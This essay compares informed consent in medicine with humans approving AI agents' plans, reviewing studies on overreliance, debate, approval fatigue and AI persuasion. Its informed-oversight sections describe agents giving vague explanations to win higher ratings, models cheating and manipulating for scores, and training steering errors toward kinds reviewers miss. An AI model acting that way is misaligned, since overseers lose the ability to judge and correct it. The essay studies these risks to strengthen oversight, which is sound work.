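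A hospital needs to know whether women are opening the link before it rewrites the website. If they aren't, a rewrite won't help, and the money would be better spent on reminders or on time to read the site at the clinic. If they open it and still get the answers wrong, the explanation needs work.

Trials that enroll only people who have opened an aid are good for measuring what it teaches, but not how many of a hospital's patients would open it. Schumacher and colleagues measured the result of offering an aid in real clinics, which is closer to the result a hospital would get. Surveys like those that Tam and colleagues pooled measure how much people end up understanding, but they don't show what would have helped.

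### Feeling informed and being informed

The studies that measured both people's understanding and their own judgments of it suggest that these judgments are somewhat informative, but not reliable enough to replace quizzes or teach-back.

The largest mismatch between self-rated and tested knowledge comes from an Argentine study of 105 people in arthritis and other rheumatology trials, which Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe. While 51% rated their knowledge of their trial as high, only 14% scored high on the test, and 28% scored low. More than 80% said they had read the whole consent form.

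Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults an imaginary consent form for a minor diagnostic procedure. Participants averaged 6.8 out of 8 on a comprehension test and rated their own understanding at 4.2 out of 5. The correlation between the two was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so people who felt they understood tended to score higher, but with many exceptions.

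In the study by Tănase and colleagues, people scored on average about as well as they thought they had, so the averages don't support the paper's claim that patients often overestimate their understanding. The correlation between people's estimates and their scores supports only a weaker conclusion, that a doctor can't learn much about a particular patient's understanding from how confident that patient is. People who scored higher were also no more or less willing to sign, so a signature would not have shown who understood the form.

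Fischer-Rosinský, Eienbröker and colleagues (2025), in *Broad consent in the emergency department*, asked patients in four German emergency departments to let researchers use their medical data. The form had separate options for items such as insurance records and tissue samples. Afterward, 95.1% of patients said they understood the content well. But when asked which options they had agreed to, 10% to 16% of them, depending on the option, gave an answer that didn't match the form.

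Across all eight options, there were 247 mismatches between what the 225 patients had chosen and what they reported a few minutes later, an average of about one per patient. The mismatches may have been concentrated in a smaller group who left several boxes blank. In most cases, patients had accepted an option but did not report accepting it. For stored samples, 12 patients made the opposite error, believing they had given permission when they had not.

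Doctors are also poor at judging whether patients have understood. Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, asked patients at an anesthesia clinic in Leipzig three questions after their consultation: what kind of anesthesia they would have, one risk of it, and what the alternatives were. Of 366 patients, 197 (54%) got at least one wrong. The anesthetists believed that 94.4% of those patients had understood, almost the same as the 95.3% for patients who got everything right.

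In whole numbers, the doctors thought that about 347 patients had understood, and about 161 of those had answered all three questions correctly:

161 / 347 ≈ 46%

This is the same as the share of all 366 patients who got everything right, so the doctors' opinion added almost no information. Some of the wrong answers may have been the doctors' fault, for example if they had barely mentioned the alternatives.

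Patients have reasons to say yes when they are confused. In the lecture *Does that make sense?*, Coleman (2026), a family doctor at Oregon Health & Science University, pointed out that people hide confusion because they feel ashamed, and that a yes-or-no question invites a yes. Patients may also wrongly think they know what a word such as "negative" or "benign" means. Coleman cites American surveys in which 92% to 97% of patients or parents said that clinicians usually or always explained things clearly. Similarly, Emanuel and colleagues found that about 95% of readers felt well informed, whichever form they had read. When nearly everyone says yes, the answer doesn't show who needs another explanation.

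A signature has the same fault, and patients may sign without even reading the form. In *Video-assisted informed consent in cardiac imaging*, a German trial with patients about to have a heart scan, a third of those who received no video had not reviewed the consent form. Giving people more time doesn't necessarily help. German clinicians interviewed for *Informed Consent in Clinical Studies Involving Human Participants* said patients rarely used the time they were given to study the documents at home.

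The Swedish prostate trial suggests that people who feel they understand a trial may also be more likely to agree to join it. Men who joined rated their understanding higher than men who declined, significantly so on four points, including which treatments were experimental. But the men who declined were more likely to know that neither treatment had been proven better, while those who joined knew more about insurance and how long the trial would last. With only about 40 men in each group, this evidence is weak, but it is a reason to worry about treating confidence as a sign of informed approval.

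### Education and literacy

Less educated people usually understand less of what they consent to. Tam and colleagues found that they were less likely to understand randomization, placebo, the right to withdraw and the fact that they were in a study. In Schumacher and colleagues' Alliance trial, women without a college degree scored 6.3 points lower than those with one (2.4 to 10.3), after adjustment for age, race and neighborhood. This gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the decision aid.

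Black women scored 7.5 points lower on knowledge than white women but felt at least as well informed, so a clinic that only asked patients how well informed they felt would not have noticed the gap. Because Schumacher and colleagues tested knowledge after the consultation, they suggest that the gap may partly reflect how surgeons talk to different patients.

The education gap varies widely. In the Malian vaccine trial, 85% of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural ones. Tănase and colleagues found no difference by education, which they attribute to the clear text. They may be right, but about 70% of their participants had a degree and all had volunteered for an online questionnaire, so the study had few people on whom to test that explanation.

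Surveys probably underestimate how much people misunderstand, because those most likely to struggle often don't take part. The Alliance trial excluded women who needed an interpreter. In the German emergency departments, staff judged that 353 of 1,138 patients could not give consent, most often because of a language barrier.

### What people forget

Bär and colleagues cite a study in which researchers questioned patients two weeks after a doctor had explained the risks of anesthesia. A quarter couldn't remember any complication, and 37% couldn't remember the major ones. Without a test on the day of the explanation, we can't tell how much they had forgotten and how much they had never taken in.

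The advantage from a decision aid can fade too. *Decision aids on breast conserving surgery for early stage breast cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes trials in which women who used an aid knew more than the others soon afterward but not at a later follow-up. The women who used the aid may have forgotten what they learned, or the others may have caught up as they talked to surgeons and had treatment. The loss of the difference between groups doesn't show which happened. The same uncertainty applies to the teach-back studies, in which some gains disappeared within two weeks and others lasted six weeks.

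Forgetting matters more in a two-year trial than before an operation next week, because a trial participant has to remember throughout that she can leave. Tam and colleagues found that people tested later were less likely to name a risk or understand confidentiality, but they found no such decline for the right to withdraw. People may therefore remember that they can leave a study after forgetting the risks that would give them a reason to.

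## Experiments on people judging AI output

The trials and surveys discussed so far tested whether people understood a proposal from a doctor or researcher. Experiments with AI systems more often test whether people accept a system's good answers and reject its bad ones. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will make the correct decision 95% of the time without understanding anything, but will also approve every bad proposal. Whether approval is meaningful therefore depends on how many bad answers people catch, and researchers can measure that reliably only if they know which answers are bad.

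No published trial appears to have tested a decision aid or teach-back with people who have to approve an AI system's proposal. In the closest experiments, people get an explanation with the AI's answer, have to answer questions before they decide, or hear a second AI system argue the other side.

### Explanations and sources

Early tests of whether explanations help people spot wrong AI answers, by letting them check the reasoning, were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were, on tasks from three datasets. The advice improved people's results, but explaining it brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

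Modern chatbots explain their answers much more fluently, but the same problem remains. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an AI answer to every question, and half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

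| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The overall levels are unusually poor because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5, so average accuracy rose slightly while people caught fewer mistakes. That could be a good trade for trivia, but it is a bad one if approving a bad plan does far more harm than refusing a useful one.

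When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to its answer also reduced the share of people who said they would probably ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. The explanation raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7.

Sources did better because they raised agreement with the AI's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones. But 189 of 308 participants never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and most still accepted the wrong answer.

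Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. Some people noticed the contradictions, but people still agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how hard it is to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance (accepting wrong AI answers) only when checking the explanation was easier than solving the problem alone. Plans that follow strict rules may be easier to check. In a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explanations helped people judge AI plans more accurately for problems written in a formal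 planning language. Having the AI refine its plan seemed to increase people's trust but not their accuracy.

### Making people think before they approve

If people skim explanations, a designer can try to make them think by using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that withheld information or had people commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, these designs reduced people's tendency to defer to the AI more reliably than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

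The benefit doesn't always carry over to professional decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh and colleagues ran the experiment closest to approving a proposal. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan for each of five writing tasks, along with a draft based on the plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. Before giving their final verdict, participants did one of the following:

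- clicked "Proceed" (the control group);
- said what the AI had assumed in choosing one of the steps;
- picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed;
- answered both kinds of question.

The researchers then read each person's written feedback to see whether it identified the error. People who answered the question about assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than those who answered the "what if" question (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from people who had just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. It did rank first, but the result doesn't establish that asking it was better than asking no question. Their test also treated about 285 judgments from 95 people as if each came from a different person, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

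A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite: the assumptions question cut the odds of an accurate verdict to 0.45 times those of the control group (p = 0.002). The researchers probably made a mistake in coding the data, because the adjusted ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the raw ranking, and the adjusted analysis rates the tasks with planted errors as easier even though people did worse on them. If the model was in fact predicting inaccurate verdicts, the assumptions question multiplied the odds of an accurate one by about 2.2. Until someone checks the coding, the experiment is weak evidence on whether the question helps or hurts.

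Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, although it had the worst results. The forced questions did not significantly increase mental workload. They had no right or wrong answers, so a participant who had misread the plan could give a mistaken answer without being corrected, whereas a nurse using teach-back would correct a patient's mistake.

The experiment closest to teach-back comes from education. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people at European universities studied a concept and solved a logic puzzle with one of four AI tools. People who used an ordinary chatbot learned the least but felt that they understood a lot. People's sense of how much they understood matched their test results most closely when the tool had them put the AI's output into their own words, though this took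 more mental effort. People learned the most with a tool that gave guided hints instead of answers.

Unlike most of this research, the experiment measured understanding. But each tool had only about 21 users, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. Participants were also trying to learn something and had no proposal to accept or refuse. Restating an idea may help people notice gaps in their own knowledge without helping them find a flaw in a plan.

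The randomized experiment *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) tested a method similar to teach-to-goal for online privacy consent. People took a quiz on a privacy policy, and in three groups those who scored too low could review the policy and try again. About 66% of them improved, but the questions were the same both times, so memory and luck could explain some of the gain, as they could in teach-to-goal.

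### Hearing the other side

With explanations and forced questions, the approver still hears from only one AI system. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that if one system hides a flaw, the other will point it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so that the person can't succeed by always agreeing.

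Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Debaters optimized to be persuasive helped even more. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that debate without such hidden information didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone, though their judges were weaker AI models, not people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges heard from a single adviser. Stronger advisers made the judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right.

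Two newer studies tested debate on people who began with mistaken beliefs as well as people who began with correct ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

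| Experiment | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific developments, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific developments, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate did better both times. The single adviser lowered accuracy most among people who had started with mainstream views on COVID-19, from 63% to 56%.

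Carro and colleagues found a 16-point gain in accuracy after a debate, but their experiment doesn't clearly show that the judges ended up doing better than chance. Their percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterward. With only two answers to choose from, people who guessed would be right about half the time. This group happened to start below that level, so part of its gain could come from moving back toward it. The 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

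Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could use what they had heard. After a debate on one claim, another group answered a question about a different claim on the same topic, as in a good comprehension check. They were right 58% of the time, but this too could be chance (interval 49% to 67%). Every other result in the table measures whether judges chose the correct answer, which they can do without understanding the science, for example by noticing that one debater dodged a question.

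After a debate, people's confidence was a fairly useful guide to whether they were right. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence rating of 75 or more out of 100. Combining several people's votes also helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes by confidence, group decisions went from 46% right before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

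### Approving an agent's plans and actions

People in these experiments knew that their task was to judge an answer. Someone who uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, usually wants to get the task done, but may have to approve the agent's plan, each action or both. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), for example, people could edit an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as a currency transaction, then approve or change each action as it came up.

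People often look for signs that something has gone wrong and stop if they find none. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a defect that passed all the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

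Clearer displays can make people faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

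*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar action. They reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Neither figure shows how well people judge. Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be right. Users may also reject a plan because they thought of something they prefer, not because they found a flaw. Still, the gap suggests that people give more thought to a single plan than to the hundredth command. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

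To measure how many bad requests people catch, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands:

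943 / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. On this evidence, a tired human reviewer adds almost no protection beyond the automated check.

Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, which probably made them less careful. A high catch rate also doesn't show how many harmless commands the check would block. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands that real users could catch three times as many and still miss more than half. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions that could seriously affect live systems.

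The study measured whether testers correctly refused the command, not whether they understood it. Some may not have known what it would do, and others perhaps could have understood it but didn't read it. An explanation might help the first group, but it wouldn't help people who skip the text.

### What programmers understand of AI-assisted code

People need some understanding of how code works to review it, and they may understand it less well when they write it with AI. In a 2026 randomized trial, Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two short tasks with a programming library they had never used. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

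The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (p = 0.01). If the two groups were equal in size, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 17-point gap is 4 to 30 points. The AI group's estimated shortfall is larger than the average gain from a medical decision aid. The groups differed most on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could explain that difference.

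How people used the assistant seemed to matter a good deal:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
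| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

The 86% gives some support for asking questions before accepting AI work, since those two people let the AI write the code just as the delegators did. But it comes from only two people, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to a style. Engineers who already understood more may have asked better questions. A proper test would randomly require some people to ask questions about the finished code, then give them faulty code and see whether they refused it. Anthropic's quiz measured understanding a few minutes after the task, but not whether that understanding would have changed what the engineers approved.

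Other studies also found that AI improves people's speed more than their understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), people changing an existing program finished a task in about 11 minutes with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and 21 minutes without it, but understood the program no better with it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which do more of the work themselves, made people more productive but harmed their understanding.

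### AI systems that argue better than experts

The person approving a proposal may also be hearing about it from an unusually persuasive source. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

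Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

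The effect extended to donations in a fourth experiment, in which people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage in persuading people seems to come mostly from the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. This suggests that capping the length of an AI system's argument for its own proposal would make the argument less persuasive, though the experiments don't show whether people would understand more.

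People were also very poor at telling when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. So someone who feels well informed after a long conversation with an AI system may have absorbed many falsehoods.

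These experiments measured opinions on questions with no correct answer, so they don't show that people accepted bad policies. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, which the developer of an honest assistant would not do. The effects mostly faded, with AI's effect on attitudes falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading is reassuring for public opinion, but it offers little protection to someone who approves a plan minutes after reading the case for it.

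### Proposals on which experts disagree

All the tests of correct acceptance need an answer key. Researchers have one for factual questions and planted errors, but even experts may disagree about the right decision on an ambitious proposal, such as a plan for a new line of research.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score experiment proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated how often researchers from different pairs would agree on which of two proposals was better. The estimate was 53% before discussion, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It was 68% after discussion, counting only preferences from researchers who said they were strongly confident.

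The final benchmark reached 77% because Baig and colleagues kept only 92 comparisons in which the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This filter makes the benchmark a better test for AI models, but it removes most of the close comparisons, so the result is weak evidence of how well people judge an ordinary proposal. The best AI model agreed with the experts on 60% of the comparisons, so AI couldn't reliably supply the correct answers either.

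A non-expert approver can hardly do better than this by learning what the experts know. Experts who agree can also share a mistake. In the discussions, researchers turned out to have disagreed for two reasons. Sometimes one had misread the proposal, which a comprehension check might have caught. In other cases, both had understood it and still disagreed about whether the technique would work.

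## Whether the tools would carry over to AI proposals

Since nobody appears to have tested a decision aid or teach-back on people who approve AI proposals, the case for using them there is an argument from medicine. It has three premises:

- decision aids and teach-back raise people's understanding of a proposal;
- people who understand a proposal better are more likely to refuse it if it is bad;
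- the conditions that let the tools work in medicine also hold for AI proposals.

Strong evidence shows that decision aids raise understanding, and the evidence for teach-back is more mixed, but the usual care they were compared with was often a weak baseline. Someone approving an AI system's plan may already have pages of fluent explanation, and an aid would have to improve on that.

It is much less certain that better understanding leads people to refuse bad proposals. Most medical trials offered only reasonable options, and in experiments with AI answers, explanations often led people to accept more of the wrong ones. Understanding helps an approver spot a bad proposal only if it covers whatever makes the proposal bad. A woman who dreads a second operation may turn down a lumpectomy once she learns that she might need another operation afterward, but she could not learn from survival rates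 that the surgeon had misread her scan.

Decision aids therefore help most when a sound proposal doesn't suit the person approving it. An AI system's plan can be unsuitable in the same way, but it can also have a flaw that isn't mentioned in its description.

### The conditions in medicine

The table compares the breast cancer decision with two AI proposals, one routine and one at the edge of what people know.

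| Condition | Surgery for early breast cancer | Moving a shop's records to a new database | A new method for making AI systems safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few options | Two main operations | A few, if the agent lists them | Many, including some that nobody has thought of |
| Outcome rates known from trials | Yes | Perhaps records of similar moves | None |
| An answer key someone can vouch for | Doctors and researchers | An engineer | Possibly nobody |
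| An aid not written by the party seeking consent | Often | If the company arranges it | If another expert can follow the method |
| An explainer who can spot errors | A nurse or surgeon | An engineer | Possibly nobody |
| Few decisions per person | Usually one | Dozens a week, if agents ask often | A few |

Medicine doesn't fully meet all these conditions either. Clinicians disagreed about one of the answers on the breast surgery test, and surgeons routinely explain operations they hope to perform. One unmet condition therefore weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

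Some of the gaps are easy to close. A company can require its agent to list alternatives, including doing nothing, and can limit how often the agent asks for approval. Data on outcomes accumulates as agents repeat tasks, although a new version of an agent may fail more or less often than the old one. It is harder to get an honest decision aid from a system that benefits from approval.

### An aid written by the system that wants approval

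Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a version of this problem "informed oversight". The problem arises from his proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

This design makes the agent's behavior depend on how good the overseer's judgment is. An overseer who wants original art but can't recognize plagiarism will give a copied picture a high rating. Watching the agent closely may not help, because a person could see all the network traffic that an AI security system monitors and still not realize that some of it was an attack.

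One remedy that Christiano raised is to have the agent explain each action and to reward it for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose that an agent can describe a risky plan fully or vaguely, and that the two descriptions earn these invented scores:

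- full explanation: 5 for the plan + 3 for informativeness = 8
- vague explanation: 9 for the plan + 1 for informativeness = 10

The vague explanation scores higher. Tripling the weight on informativeness would reverse the result (14 to 12), but the agent might then choose actions because they are easy to explain. Someone would also have to judge how informative an explanation is without knowing what it leaves out.

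Christiano now sees evidence of this kind of behavior. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that he argued in that year's Hinton Lectures that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Even a system that never lied could bias an aid by how it framed true numbers. Someone other than the system seeking approval should therefore write the aid, or at least check it against the full plan.

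### When nobody can mark the quiz

Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to train its successor and predicts that the successor will be safe. The argument is 400 pages of mathematics, and no researcher at the company can follow all of it, but someone still has to approve or refuse the training run.

Staff could quiz approvers on how long the proposed training will take, what it will cost and what chance of disaster the system has estimated. If the estimate is 1 in 1,000, an approver who answers "1 in 1,000" is right about what the proposal says. But nobody can mark an answer to the most important question, whether the estimate is correct.

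A decision aid for an AI proposal would also lack the rate of harm, and nobody running a teach-back session could correct a mistaken belief about the danger. The approver could score 100 on a comprehension test and be no better at refusing a bad plan. She might also feel well informed, and the company could show her perfect score to anyone who questioned the decision.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* examines a similar problem in the use of AI agents for safety research. The 2026 paper argues that undetected errors are likely to be worse in AI research than in human research, for four reasons:

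- training pushes agents' mistakes toward the kinds that human reviewers are least likely to catch;
- the mistakes may not resemble those people make;
- some arguments may be impossible for people to evaluate;
- agents that share data and training may make the same mistakes.

The effect of training can be large. Imagine 100 bad proposals, 80 with obvious flaws and 20 with subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 74 of the 100 proposals. If the developer then trains the system to stop producing the kinds of proposal they caught, 8 with obvious flaws and 18 with subtle ones remain. On a new batch with that mix, the same reviewers would catch:

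(0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18) / 26 = 9 / 26 ≈ 35%

Their catch rate falls from 74% to 35% even though they are as careful as before. A test with the older, more obvious flaws would not show the drop.

Shared mistakes also limit how much a second AI system can help by writing or marking the quiz. If two checkers each miss 10% of flaws independently, only 1% of flaws get past both, but if they always miss the same flaws, the full 10% still do.

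The company could look for evidence that doesn't require anyone to follow the argument. It could try the method on a small model first, but a larger one might behave differently. It could also compare the system's past predictions with what happened. That works well for common events and badly for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 comparable trials without a single failure:

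0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The approver can also refuse any plan whose good consequences she can't foresee herself. Christiano has discussed a similar rule for training, under which an agent earns a high reward only when its overseer can anticipate that the action will turn out well. But the agent then stops using predictions the overseer can't make, and those predictions may be the main reason for having the agent. A company that followed the rule could fall behind one that didn't.

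### Consequences without mechanisms

The best reply to this objection is that patients often agree to things they don't understand. A woman can consent to a mastectomy without knowing how the surgeon will control the bleeding. The questions on the breast surgery test cover survival, recurrence and treatment, not surgical technique. Someone approving an AI plan may likewise need to understand its consequences but not how it works.

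Medical ethics and Christiano's work both give this reply some support. *Meaning and Elements*, Encyclopedia.com's entry on informed consent, says patients need to understand only the "material" risks, those a reasonable patient needs to know to choose among the alternatives. Christiano has similarly written that an overseer needs to understand the facts a model "knows", which is less than fully understanding what the model is doing.

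Philosophers disagree about how much understanding valid consent requires. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on informed consent, the usual standard is that a person fully understands everything disclosed to her. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) hold that a person gives informed consent when she has "substantial" understanding, is largely free of other people's control, and intentionally authorizes a professional to go ahead.

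They distinguish this from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In one of their examples, a well-informed 19-year-old chooses to give her injured twin a kidney, in a state where people can't legally consent to surgery until they are 21. She has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. The reverse happens when a patient signs a form she hasn't understood. Someone can likewise satisfy company policy by clicking an approval button without knowing what she has allowed.

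Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish authorizing a plan from going along with it. A patient who gives in to a doctor's orders has submitted, whereas someone who authorizes a plan takes on some responsibility for what follows. By that standard, a programmer who clicks "yes" to an agent's hundredth request without reading it has probably authorized very little.

In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue for a much lower standard. They say that a person needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to, and that she doesn't have to understand the risks.

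Even this minimal standard can rule out some approvals. In one of their cases, Vincent lets a doctor put "a needle" into his arm, picturing the kind used for blood tests. The doctor uses a much wider biopsy needle, which Vincent would have refused. His consent is valid if he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, but not if he took it to mean the small kind and the doctor meant the wide one. An agent creates the same problem when it asks to "clean up old records" and then deletes them, though the approver thought it would archive them. Teach-back is well suited to catching this kind of misunderstanding.

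In *What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), Millum and Bromwich's main argument against requiring more compares two researchers testing a drug. One knows of risks A and B and discloses both, along with the possibility of unknown risks. The other makes the same disclosure but also knows of risk C and keeps it secret. Both participants understand the same facts, yet only the first gives valid consent. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the second participant's consent is invalid because of the researcher's control over the decision, not because of what the participant understands.

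The argument doesn't fully refute Faden and Beauchamp. They also require that a person be largely free of others' control, so they can agree that the secret invalidates consent and still insist that people understand the serious risks they have heard about. They can also accept that a risk nobody knows about need not invalidate consent, because they require substantial rather than complete understanding.

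The harder problem for AI proposals is that an approver usually can't tell whether the system found no further risk or found one and left it out, since the one-page summary can be the same in either case. Even on Millum and Bromwich's view, then, valid approval may require some way to find out what information the system has, which is again the problem of informed oversight.

Valid consent also isn't the same as meaningful approval. Millum and Bromwich recognize a separate duty, which grows with the stakes, to help people make good decisions. They describe Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. His consent may be valid, but they agree that it seems wrong to enroll him. A quick "yes" may be enough to let an agent rename a file, but not to let it delete a company's records.

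A patient who consents waives a right over her own body, whereas a manager who approves an agent's plan is often deciding for other people, such as the customers whose data the agent will handle. The manager's approval is supposed to protect those people, and its validity doesn't show that they were protected.

Another weakness of the reply from surgery is that patients can concentrate on the consequences because other people have checked the mechanism. Researchers have measured the outcomes in trials, a licensing board has assessed the surgeon, and courts can hold her liable. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, a lack of informed consent can help to establish negligence or battery in the United States, and federally funded research there usually requires a review of consent procedures. Without such institutions, a patient would have only the surgeon's word that women live equally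 long after either operation.

The person asked to approve the 400-page plan has only the AI system's description of its consequences. Understanding that description is therefore enough when someone independent can vouch for its accuracy, as an engineer often can for routine software work.

### A worked example: moving a shop's records

The manager of an online shop isn't an engineer, but she has to approve what the shop's AI agent does to its software. The agent proposes a database migration, which means copying five years of orders from an old storage system to a cheaper one, then switching the shop over. An engineer turns the agent's plan into a one-page aid. The figures below are invented.

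| | Switch everything on Sunday night | Move in stages over four weeks | Keep the old database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned closure | 3 hours | None | None |
| Chance of closing for a day or more | 5 in 100 | 1 in 100 | None from moving |
| Chance of losing some orders for good | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 | None from moving |
| Engineer's time | 1 day | 6 days | None |
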